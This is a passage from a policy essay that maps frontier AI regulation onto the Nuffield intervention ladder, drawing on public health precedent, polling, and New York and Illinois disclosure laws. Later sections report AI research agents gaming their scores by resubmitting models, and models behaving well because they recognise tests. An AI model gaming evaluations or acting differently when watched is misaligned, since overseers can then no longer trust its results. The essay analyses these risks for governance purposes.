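Some systemic measures fit on the ladder, such as the rule against unhealthy ingredients on rung 7. Fluoridation changes a whole water supply, and according to the 2021 article *Community Water Fluoridation*, its supporters try to place it under "restrict choice", because people have few alternatives other than buying bottled water. Better hospital ventilation is harder to place because it neither adds to nor removes the staff's choices, and a policy maker working through the rungs might never think of it.

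As a remedy, Paetkau proposes an "intervention stairway" that would include systemic factors and show more accurately who is responsible for improving them. The Journal of Medical Ethics published his paper in 2024 with five commentaries and a reply. One commentary, by Smith and Gauthier, discussed the ethical appraisal of systemic measures. Another, by Meylan-Stevenson and Saunders, was titled "Extending the ladder".

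In *Systemic intervention can be intrusive, too*, Johnson (2024) objects to the argument in Paetkau's thesis that measures which work without changing individual behaviour are less intrusive than those that restrict or eliminate individual choice. That may be true for the individual, but an emissions standard can force a carmaker to redesign its engines and a driver to pay more for a car. A systemic measure therefore needs an estimate of its intrusiveness like any other, and that estimate has to include the effects on companies and people further along the chain.

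In *Playing twister on the stairs* (2024), Dawson agreed that the ladder assumes a narrow range of policies, but he thought that Paetkau's diagnosis did not go far enough and that the stairway was "more confusing than helpful". In his 2016 article, he had already rejected the picture of a free individual facing an oppressive state, which he thought hopeless for problems such as pollution and climate change. Paetkau stood by his proposal in a reply, *The intervention stairway: a defence and clarifications* (2024).

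The dispute over metaphors probably matters less than the missing options. Paetkau says that his broader approach is compatible with the Council's necessity test, and that the test would often favour systemic measures because they interfere so little with individuals. If so, a government could answer much of his complaint by listing more options before it compares them. It would need to be careful, because some parties benefit from a short list. Chater and Loewenstein argue that corporations have long promoted policies that address individuals in order to resist changes to the system in which individuals live.

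### When the restricted party is a company

Most of the stricter proposals for frontier AI would bind a few large developers, and the case for protecting their freedom differs from the case for protecting a person's. Mill defended individual freedom on the grounds that people know their own interests best and should direct their own lives. A company has no life to direct in that sense, and a catastrophe caused by its model would mainly harm other people. The Council's firm prohibition on coercing adults to lead healthy lives therefore has no close counterpart in rules for AI developers. As far as autonomy is concerned, a rule that binds Google or OpenAI should need less justification than an equally strict rule for individuals. The public may agree, since Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that people accept highly intrusive health measures when these are directed at industry.

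But restrictions on a company can also affect other people. If a government forbids developers to publish the weights of their most capable models, the ban directly binds only a few firms, but it also prevents researchers and small businesses from running their own copies. Byskov's question about valuable freedoms helps compare these effects. The developer may lose some income and influence, while a university laboratory may lose its only affordable means of studying such a model. A ranking of AI measures should therefore estimate the intrusion on developers and on everyone else separately before combining the two.

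Some parts of the order would hold up against every objection so far. A halt to both training and releasing new models is more intrusive than a halt to release alone, because it adds a restriction to the milder measure, as in Byskov's example of the man barred from work and also from his friends. The order is much less secure when two measures restrict different things. A tax on computing power would normally be on rung 6 and a licensing rule on rung 7 or 8. But a very high tax could stop all but the richest companies from training a large model, whereas a licence that regulators granted to every applicant within a week would stop nobody. To compare the two, a government would need to know the tax rate and the licence conditions.

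A version of Paetkau's complaint also applies to AI. The health ladder directs attention to individuals, and a ladder for AI could direct it just as narrowly to developers. A government that compared only ways of restraining developers would leave out useful measures that don't restrict them. For example, power companies could repair weaknesses in their software before an attacker uses a model to find them, and hospitals could store protective equipment in case someone releases an engineered virus. These precautions would do little against a model that people could no longer control, but they might reduce the damage from deliberate misuse.

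## What studies and governments found when they used the ladder

In November 2010 a coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats made the ladder part of official health policy in England. The UK Government's *Healthy Lives, Healthy People* (2010), a White Paper formally setting out what ministers intended to do, reproduced all eight rungs. Since then researchers have mostly used the ladder in surveys to test whether people object more to measures on higher rungs.

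### The White Paper of 2010

Ministers promised "the least intrusive approach necessary to achieve the desired effect", which is close to the threshold rule. But two paragraphs later they described the step-by-step rule, saying they would start with voluntary agreements with business and consider "moving up" the ladder if those failed.

The White Paper also gave a narrow example of failure, in which companies had not met their commitments after an agreed period. Ministers would then consider regulation. But a company that had promised very little could meet its commitments without improving anyone's health, and the government would have no obvious reason to move up the ladder.

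The UK Government used the ladder only for policies to help people live more healthily. For pandemic flu, chemical spills, radiation and terrorism, ministers expected central government to take a strong lead and intervene directly. The catastrophes people fear from AI are more like these emergencies than like the harms of a poor diet, so the English precedent for using the ladder on AI risk is weaker than it first appears.

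Ministers were blunter about the policy in public. In a Commons statement of 30 November 2010 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Health White Paper*, 2010), the government promised to nudge people by working with industry "rather than nannying" them. A UK Government press release described the ladder as a model for staying out of people's everyday lives wherever possible. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2010) welcomed the White Paper but did not accept that emphasis. Its director, Hugh Whittall, agreed that public-health programmes should minimise undue coercion, but said the harm from excessive drinking gave the government "an ethical obligation to implement tougher measures".

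Dawson thinks the coalition read the ladder in the most natural way, as an instruction to try all the mild options first. In his view, ministers used it to justify an ideological commitment to voluntary deals and information campaigns, and did not engage with the evidence about what works. He does not hold the Council responsible for this, but thinks it should have foreseen it. His criticism is somewhat unfair to the White Paper, in which ministers promised to assess the evidence rigorously and decide case by case, but it fits their later conduct better.

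### The Responsibility Deal

The voluntary agreements became the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which ministers launched in 2011. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity or health at work, submitted plans to carry them out, and agreed to report progress every year. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, expected the deal to achieve more than legislation would, faster and at lower cost. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, brought together the results of an independent evaluation that ran from 2012 to 2015.

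Industry had a large say in what the pledges contained. In September 2013, 16 of the 21 members of the group that oversaw the Deal represented major industries, and only one was an academic. Alcohol companies and their trade associations held 11 of the 15 places on the alcohol network, including the chair. One of the network's pledges was to label more than 80% of products by December 2013 with the units of alcohol, the official drinking guidelines and a warning about drinking in pregnancy. Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association, took part in the early discussions and then refused to sign. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to conflicts of interest and to weak policies that favoured industry, and they could not tell what would happen to companies that broke their pledges.

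Most of the pledges that partners chose were to inform people or enable them to choose, which are rungs 2 and 3. For diet, the evidence favoured pricing, limits on marketing and reducing sugar, but Knai and colleagues found none of these in the food pledges. They estimated that the Deal had probably brought about 26% of the reported activity for food, 15% for physical activity, 11% for alcohol and 7% for health at work. Companies had mostly promised things they were already doing or had already planned. Some food companies told the media that they would have preferred regulation, because it would have bound their competitors too.

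The evaluators concluded that the Deal had not met its objectives. They could not measure its effect on health directly because they had no suitable comparison group and no data from before it began, and companies' reports varied in quality. They based their conclusion on the inference that pledges are unlikely to make a population healthier if they change little of what companies do and use methods with a poor record. This seems reasonable, but the size of any missed benefit remains unknown.

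Salt reduction gives a rough idea of what a different voluntary scheme could achieve. From 2003 to 2010, the Food Standards Agency also relied on agreements with food companies, but it set targets for 85 categories of food and monitored progress itself, while ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate. National surveys that measured salt in urine samples suggest that men's average daily intake fell by about 0.20 grams a year in that period, and by about 0.11 grams a year from 2011 to 2014, when companies had more control over the targets. Women's intake followed a similar pattern. There were few surveys after 2011, and something else may have slowed the decline. But both schemes were voluntary, which suggests that the Deal's weakness had more to do with who set the targets and what happened to companies that missed them than with its being voluntary.

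Ministers also seem to have confused "voluntary" with "low on the ladder". Each rung describes an effect on people's choices, and a voluntary agreement is one way to produce that effect. If every baker agrees to use less salt, shoppers lose the saltier loaf just as they would under a law. A government could therefore seek voluntary agreements with the effect of a higher rung, such as limits on marketing. Knai and colleagues point out that such voluntary limits can work.

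The evaluators mistakenly described the ladder as ranking measures by their ability to meet public-health goals, when it ranks them by intrusiveness. The mild measures in the Deal were probably weak, but the evidence for that came from studies of labels and campaigns, not from the measures' position on the ladder.

### Public support from rung to rung

Ramamoorthy and colleagues reviewed research on whether public acceptance falls as measures become more intrusive. They searched six databases for studies that had used the ladder to assess public support for measures on diet and physical activity. They found 83 records and kept 15 studies from 2013 to 2024. Eleven were cross-sectional surveys, which question a group of people at one point in time. The others were two systematic reviews, one set of focus groups and one analysis of policy documents.

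The evidence is narrower than one might expect from 15 studies. Eight were Canadian, and four of those eight probably drew on only two surveys, since two report a sample of 2,400 people and the other two report a sample of 27,162.

Support generally fell as the measures became more intrusive. Information and help with choosing did well in all the studies, and bans and other restrictions usually did worst. The middle rungs produced mixed results:

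- Some studies found more support for a changed default, such as a different standard side dish in restaurants, than for less intrusive measures. But separate bike lanes and a citywide speed limit of 40 km/h, which the reviewers classed as changed defaults, received less support than some stricter measures.
- People strongly welcomed incentives for healthy eating but were cooler about incentives for exercise, such as tax credits.
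- Taxes on unhealthy food were unpopular by themselves. More people accepted them if the government also cut taxes on healthier food.

The exceptions at the top of the ladder matter more for AI. People readily accepted strict measures that protected children, such as compulsory school exercise and bans on advertising unhealthy food to them. They also gave more support to strict rules for the food industry, including compulsory recipe changes, and often considered them fair.

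Only one study, a telephone survey of 1,000 people in Canada about sugary drinks, asked about the bottom rung, which is doing nothing or simply monitoring. Most other researchers left it out, often because they regarded it as the status quo rather than a measure. In the Canadian survey, equal proportions agreed and disagreed with this option. If people judged policies only by how little they intrude, it should have been the most popular. This is only one survey, but it suggests that support may rise from the first rung to the second before it falls.

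Ramamoorthy and colleagues also found that people often thought less intrusive measures worked better, and supported them partly for that reason. The Responsibility Deal gives reason to doubt that belief, at least for information about food and alcohol. A poll can therefore show high support for a campaign that would achieve very little, and some of that support might disappear if people knew that.

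The review covered whether people found measures acceptable, so it cannot show which ones work. Every study measured support before the government had introduced the policy, and people may change their minds once they have lived with a measure, as they did with pasteurised milk. The reviewers did not formally assess the quality of the studies or combine their figures, so they could report that support falls as measures become more intrusive, but not how much it falls from one rung to the next. Low support also does not show that a measure is unjustified, since a majority can be wrong about what a minority needs.

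### Assigning policies to rungs

These findings depend on researchers putting each policy on the right rung, and they did not all do it the same way. One German study in the review grouped disincentives with bans as "highly intrusive", while another put them in a middle group with incentives and defaults. A tax on sugary drinks would therefore count as highly intrusive in the first study but moderately intrusive in the second.

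Nykiforuk, Thomson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing support for mental health policies among policy influencers*, used a survey conducted in Alberta and Manitoba, Canada, in the winter of 2019–20. It had reached 3,701 members of the public and 420 officials, journalists and other people with influence over policy. Two research assistants assigned 16 mental-health policies to rungs. Earlier accounts of the rungs were thin and sometimes contradictory, so the team wrote its own codebook for assigning policies to them. The assistants compared their decisions after a first round and agreed on the final codes.

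All 16 policies fell on two low rungs, with three under providing information and 13 under enabling choice. Average strong support was about 59% for the first group and 61% for the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is not evidence against the expected decline in support, because the study included no policies intrusive enough to test it.

The codebook also had a rule that would greatly affect a ranking of AI policies. Coders considered only the freedom of ordinary members of the public and ignored effects on government or industry. They put compulsory mental health training for healthcare professionals under enabling choice, presumably because it gives patients better care and takes nothing from them. Under the same rule, a law requiring a handful of AI developers to obtain a licence might count as barely intrusive, but a coder who also considered the developers'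 freedom would put it near the top of the ladder.

Even a policy that clearly removes an option can be hard to place. Wood (2023), in *The Right to Protest During a Pandemic*, put Australia's COVID-19 bans on public protest on the highest rung because they eliminated a choice. She also noted that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics regarded bans on mass gatherings as less restrictive than other pandemic measures, because people can otherwise carry on with their lives. Both judgements are reasonable, since the first concerns one activity and the second concerns a person's life as a whole. The rungs also do not reflect how long a measure lasts, although Wood thought that a temporary ban could have been justified early in the pandemic and that a long one was not.

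### Opinion on AI measures

If the general pattern applied to AI, people would like disclosure best and a ban least. If the exception for industry applied instead, strict rules for developers would also be popular. American polls from 2026 support the second expectation, except when respondents can choose safety standards instead of a ban.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published in July, is a survey of 1,690 American adults that covered several measures separately and has a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is based on a survey on 10 and 11 June in which 1,007 likely voters chose between two options at a time. The results given below for that survey come from the institute's online account of it, *The AI Safety Majority*, and have a margin of error of 4.2 points.

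| Poll | What people were considering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Companies must publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems | 89% support |
| Verasight | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Verasight | Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
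| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no rules | 63% to 17% for the ban |

In the Verasight poll, support was nine points lower for a power to block systems than for disclosure. That is a small drop for a much more severe measure, and four in five people still supported blocking, the strictest option. Independent review before deployment had the same support as disclosure, although review could delay a company's product and disclosure need not. The wording probably raised support for blocking, since the question described the systems as "risky" and few people would want the government to be unable to stop a risky system.

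The forced choices show a clearer preference for the middle. Voters preferred standards to a ban by about three to one, but when standards were not on offer, they preferred a temporary ban to no rules by a wider ratio. Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. It may also depend on the word "temporary", so the 21% and the 63% are not directly comparable. "Mandatory standards" could mean anything from a reporting duty to a strict licensing system, and voters who chose it did not say which of those they would accept.

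Support for policies on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, barely declines as the policies become more restrictive. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked about prohibiting deepfakes in political campaigns and about requiring labels on all deepfakes shared publicly. The ladder would predict a clear gap in support, because a label provides information while a prohibition removes an option. In 2024 the two policies had 84% and 83% support, and neither figure has changed by more than a few points since. The comparison is imperfect because the prohibition covered only campaigns, where people may see the most harm.

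In a March Ipsos survey, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. The survey appears in *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation. The 66% would not necessarily all support a pause. Some may expect safety standards to slow development, which would be consistent with the June finding that people preferred standards to a ban.

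People seem to have less confidence in voluntary pledges, the approach England tried first. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought regulations drafted by the AI industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A government that starts with voluntary pledges because they intrude least on developers can't assume that voters will prefer them.

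Support for stricter measures may be weaker than these figures suggest. The questions mentioned safeguards and dangers but no drawbacks, such as a useful medical system arriving two years late or a university losing access to a model. Food taxes became more popular when people heard what they would get in return, so mentioning these drawbacks could reduce support for strict AI rules.

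## Matching AI policy options to the eight rungs

Nobody seems to have published a version of the Nuffield ladder for AI, and several searches of the web and research preprints found none. The ordering below is therefore new, and others could reasonably place some measures differently.

Most existing lists of AI policies follow a different principle from the ladder's. *The AI regulator's toolbox* starts with measures that apply before a model is trained, such as rules for chip companies. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* separates "hard" from "soft" governance at each stage of the industry, and treats investment and procurement as further types. Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts measures by whom they target, from chip designers to users of the finished product. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* applies a public-health framework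 to AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), but the framework centres on approval before a product goes on sale.

The closest thing to a ladder is a table in *Deciding how to respond* (Fourie, 2025), which arranges policy tools in four levels of intervention. Best-practice guides and pilot grants are "enabling", tax credits are "steering", and binding laws against harmful uses are "compulsory". The highest level, "command", includes state-run dashboards that report on risks. A dashboard takes away no options, so it would be near the bottom of the Nuffield ladder, but Fourie ranks it above a binding law. The levels seem to reflect how deeply the state is involved, not how intrusive a policy is.

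### One AI measure for each rung

The table below gives one example per rung and judges each from the developer's side.

| Rung | Kind of measure | AI example | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing or monitor | An agency collects voluntary reports of AI incidents | Everything it could do before |
| 2 | Provide information | The government publishes research on which safety methods work | Ignore the research |
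| 3 | Enable choice | The government funds a body that tests models on request | Decline the test |
| 4 | Change the default | A safety standard applies unless the developer opts out | Opt out |
| 5 | Incentives | Subsidies, or preference in government contracts, for suppliers that meet the standard | Forgo the money |
| 6 | Disincentives | Developers are liable for harm that their models cause | Release the model and risk paying damages |
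| 7 | Restrict choice | Licensing, or a compute cap | Build models that are under the cap or that regulators approve |
| 8 | Eliminate choice | A pause or a prohibition | Work only on models that the ban does not cover |

Rung 4, changing the default, is probably the least familiar in AI policy. Companies listed on the London stock market already work under a similar rule, which requires them to follow a governance code or publicly explain why they haven't. For a safety standard to be a true default, developers would have to be able to opt out without a large penalty. If opting out lost a developer its insurance or its biggest customers, the standard would work more like a disincentive.

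Compulsory disclosure is missing from the table because it doesn't fit on a single rung. A published safety report gives the public information, which suggests rung 2, but the developer is required to publish it and can't keep its results private. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, that required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity to the government. For the company, that was closer to rung 7 than to rung 2, though milder than a licence because nobody had to wait for permission.

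Work that prepares a government to regulate later is also hard to place. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Hiring engineers who could assess licence applications restricts nobody, so it belongs near the bottom of the ladder, beside doing nothing, even though a licensing system on rung 7 might not work without them.

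### The missing middle

A government that compares only safety research, licensing, compute caps and a pause is considering options on rungs 2, 7 and 8. It has none on rungs 3 to 6, although if part of the research money went to a testing body, that would count as rung 3.

The threshold rule can only choose from the options on the list. As an invented example, suppose a government wants to cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 30%, and expects a 10% cut from research, 35% from liability and 40% from licensing. If the list included only research and licensing, the government would choose licensing and could truthfully call it the least intrusive option on the list that met the target. If the list also included liability, it would choose liability. Liability might not reduce the risk that much in practice, but a government that leaves it off the list has no reason to find out.

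The gap is also a problem for the step-by-step rule. A government that began with research and found it inadequate would go straight to licensing, which is the kind of sudden jump the rule is meant to avoid.

Having an option on every rung isn't valuable in itself, however. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics designed its eight categories for diet, smoking and infection, and the best AI measures need not be spread evenly across them. Some measures have no obvious rung. Curl and Rozenshtein include antitrust law among the alternatives to regulation, and a court that broke up a large AI company would intrude on it severely while probably giving its customers more choice. They also recommend strengthening defences where possible, which restricts no developer.

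### Whose choices count

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics described rung 7 as limiting the options available to people "with the aim of protecting them", so the people who lose options also benefit. Limits on frontier AI restrict the developer mainly to protect other people. Anyone ranking AI policies on the ladder therefore has to decide whether to count the options lost by the developer, by people who use its models, or by states, which might have to accept limits under a treaty.

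The answer changes the order. The next table compares three possible measures, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Intrusion on developers | Intrusion on users | Intrusion on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest developers need approval before each release | Greatest | Moderate, since they may wait longer for a model | None |
| Anyone who uses a model with dangerous abilities must prove their identity | Least | Greatest | None |
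| Foreign inspectors may enter every large data centre | Moderate, since inspectors might see trade secrets | None | Greatest |

A different measure is the most intrusive for each of the three parties. A researcher who coded only how measures affect the public's freedom, as the Canadian mental-health study did, would rank identity checks as the most intrusive and might call the inspections harmless. A foreign ministry would probably rank the two in the opposite order.

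The original ladder covers only one government and its own population, so measures that bind states are easy to overlook. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists as many as a hundred policies. These include satellite surveillance, some of it infrared, which can detect the heat of a data centre. Such surveillance removes a state's ability to build a data centre in secret without taking any options away from developers or users.

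Rules for companies can also burden the public, as a ban on publishing model weights would. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that rules aimed early in the supply chain are especially blunt. A limit on chip sales restricts not only the chip company but also a hospital that wanted the chips for medical research, because chips work equally well for good and bad purposes. A rule about one use can leave other uses alone, but someone then has to monitor what people do with the model.

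### Loose caps and strict licences

Even for a single party, the strength of a measure matters as much here as it did with taxes and subsidies. Suppose the largest training run that anyone plans would use 10²⁷ operations. A compute cap of 10²⁸ would stop nobody for now. A licence that might take 18 months to obtain and require proof that the model couldn't help anyone make a weapon could halt most work on frontier models. Both measures are on rung 7, although the cap would restrict developers less than a large liability bill on rung 6.

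If the largest runs grew fourfold each year, they would reach the 10²⁸ cap in about 20 months, and the same law would then begin to restrict them. A licence can also become stricter without any change in the statute if regulators raise their standards. A ranking of AI measures is therefore valid only for particular terms at a particular time.

Whether a policy belongs on rung 7 or rung 8 also depends on its terms. In its 2022 guide, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics acknowledged that measures meant to restrict choice might in practice remove it, and said that intrusiveness depends on the extent of a restriction as well as its kind. A licensing scheme under which no applicant can get a licence is a prohibition, while a pause that applies only to models a hundred times larger than any now planned leaves developers as free as they were.

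A policy's effect also depends on enforcement. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns against treating policy instruments as interchangeable. A statute can create a duty but leave the details to later rules, while voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law but carry no penalty. Budgets and institutions determine whether either has any effect. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. If a licensing agency has no inspectors, the licence may restrict only careful companies, which spend a year on paperwork while careless ones ignore it.

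To place a measure on the ladder, a government needs to specify whom the measure binds, what triggers it, how strict it is and who will enforce it.

### Pairs that cannot be ranked

Some pairs are impossible to rank even with all these details. Suppose one government makes every developer liable for harm that its models cause, and another requires only the five largest developers to obtain a licence. The ladder places liability on rung 6 and licensing on rung 7, so licensing should be more intrusive. That is probably true for Google or OpenAI, since a licensing agency can stop a release, while liability only makes one financially riskier. But a two-person start-up would not need a licence, and liability could bankrupt it.

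An ordering in which some pairs cannot be ranked is called a partial order. To build one for AI measures, write *b*ₚ(*m*) for the burden that measure *m* places on party *p*. Then:

> Measure *m* is no more intrusive than measure *n* if *b*ₚ(*m*) ≤ *b*ₚ(*n*) for every party *p*.

If *m* is more restrictive for one party and *n* is more restrictive for another, neither ranks above the other. Applying this definition only requires judging, for each party separately, which of two measures that party would find more restrictive, so no one has to weigh a start-up's loss against Google's.

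Liability for all developers and licensing for the five largest cannot be ranked against each other. Doing nothing ranks below both because it burdens no developer. Combining them ranks above both because every developer bears at least as heavy a burden as under either measure alone.

Adding up the burdens would force an order, but that order would depend mostly on who chose the numbers, because nobody can measure units of freedom. Suppose liability removes 1 unit from each of 2,000 small developers and 10 from each of five large ones, while a licence removes 100 from each large developer. Liability then removes 2,050 units in total and licensing 500, which reverses the ladder's order. If each small developer lost only a tenth of a unit, liability would remove 250 and the ladder's order would return.

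A partial order is still useful for the threshold rule, though it may leave several options. The government discards any measure if another sufficiently effective measure burdens no party more and at least one party less. For example, if licensing the five largest developers would be enough, licensing all 2,005 on the same terms would be needlessly intrusive. If liability for all would also be enough, the government has to choose between liability and licensing the five on other grounds, such as cost or fairness. It may also find that they suit different parts of the industry. Curl and Rozenshtein think direct regulation is more practical where there are few companies, and that liability can be a better tool where there are too many to supervise one by one.

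### Risk tiers and the enforcement pyramid

The European Union's AI Act has a graded scheme that is easy to confuse with the ladder, but it grades AI systems rather than policy options. As Fourie describes it, the Act sorts systems into four risk groups: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Chatbots must generally be identified as machines, and spam filters have no special duties. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) call this kind of classification "the Ladder" in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, which makes the confusion more likely.

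The EU scheme groups systems by how dangerous their use is, whereas the Nuffield ladder ranks measures by how restrictive they are. The Act's groups help establish how serious the problem is, which is part of the case for any strict measure. But once a system counts as high-risk, its duties follow from the law, and regulators don't ask again whether something milder would be enough. Frontier models are awkward to classify by use because they have so many uses, and the Act deals with general-purpose models under separate rules.

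The enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), ranks the ways a regulator can respond to companies that break rules. The regulator begins at the wide base with persuasion. If the company doesn't comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks civil and later criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Most cases should end near the base, partly because companies know they could lose their licence. A company that starts to cooperate can expect gentler treatment again.

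The pyramid applies once a rule exists, whereas the ladder is for deciding which rule to have. A government can choose the rule and the penalties separately. It could back a modest reporting duty with prison sentences for lying, or a demanding licence with nothing harsher than warning letters. The pyramid is also meant to be used step by step, with a company's conduct determining what happens to it next. The English ministers who promised in 2010 to move up the ladder if voluntary agreements failed were treating it rather like a pyramid.

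*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates an AI market in which a regulator can do nothing, request voluntary commitments, publish an advisory, require safety disclosures, order an audit, impose a fine or open an emergency investigation. These options mix rules that could apply to every company, such as disclosure, with sanctions for a single company, such as a fine. When the regulator follows fixed rules, it must wait three months between requests for voluntary commitments and ten months between fines, but it can open an emergency investigation at any time. It cannot require a licence, cap compute or impose a pause, so it has no power to forbid a release.

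## Safety research, monitoring, disclosure and liability

A government can fund safety research, ask outsiders to test models, make developers publish what they know, or make them liable for harm, all without forbidding anyone to train or release a frontier AI model. These measures take little freedom from developers, who still decide what to release. That is also their main weakness, because each measure lowers the risk only if a developer or somebody else responds to it.

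### Safety research

Public funding for safety research imposes no requirements on developers. The government pays researchers to find out why models behave dangerously and how to prevent it, and hopes developers will use the results. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.

AI agents can now do part of the work of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of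 training on one chip, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. For example, if a model resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. They combined the results of several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

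For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

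A smaller trial came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for so little work, though the score does not measure failures outside the ten.

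The agents depend on someone having built a test for the failure. A new or rare failure has no test, and some research questions are so open-ended that people cannot easily judge the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model, much as the Australian cycling lessons seem to have made children overconfident. That could be worse than having no research if it led developers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

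Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that other agents might try harder.

A sound finding reduces risk only if developers adopt it. Suppose a new training method halves the risk from any model that uses it. If the developers who adopt it account for 40% of the total risk, the total falls by only 20%. Careful developers will probably adopt it first, and they may account for the smallest share of the risk. Others may hesitate because the method takes time or might make their models less useful. Chen and colleagues checked for lost ability in only three areas, so a developer could reasonably worry about the rest. A government could require developers to use the method, but that policy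 would go beyond research and restrict developers' choices.

### Monitoring and outside evaluation

Monitoring can mean just collecting incident reports, but for frontier AI it increasingly includes testing the models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and tries to defeat their safeguards. It relies on developers to give it access. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

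Evaluators are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. Breaking into a simulated company network once proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better instructions or more time. Chen and colleagues note that some of the harder failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which makes them slow and expensive to look for.

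Rare failures are hard to catch in testing. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of finding it. If the public uses the model for a million sessions a day, the failure will occur about 100 times a day.

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. A narrow test can mislead evaluators too. When the agents trained a model against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that knows which test an evaluator will use could therefore train its model to pass without making it much safer, so evaluators have good reason to keep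 some of their tests secret.

Finding a dangerous ability in a model reduces risk only if somebody acts on the finding. If the AI Security Institute discovers that a model can help someone break into a power grid, the developer could delay the release or add safeguards, or power companies could repair the weakness first. But the Institute has no legal power to block a release, and a voluntary review leaves the decision with the developer. Some companies have safety frameworks that specify in advance what they will do if a test reveals a particular ability. Without such a commitment, or a regulator with power to act, it is hard to say how much evaluation will reduce risk.

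### Disclosure and audit in New York and Illinois

Disclosure laws are meant to make it harder for a developer to ignore what it knows. Officials can learn of problems earlier, outsiders can criticise weak precautions, and a developer that has to describe its procedures may notice gaps in them. California's law was the first of the current state laws on frontier AI and, according to Alston & Bird, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

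New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table compares the two state laws with the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

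| | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Starting date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Not among the four commitments |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | No reporting deadline |
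| Outside audit | Not required | Every year | Promised, with no detailed standard |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same | None |

The final text of New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of risks from models it uses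 internally.

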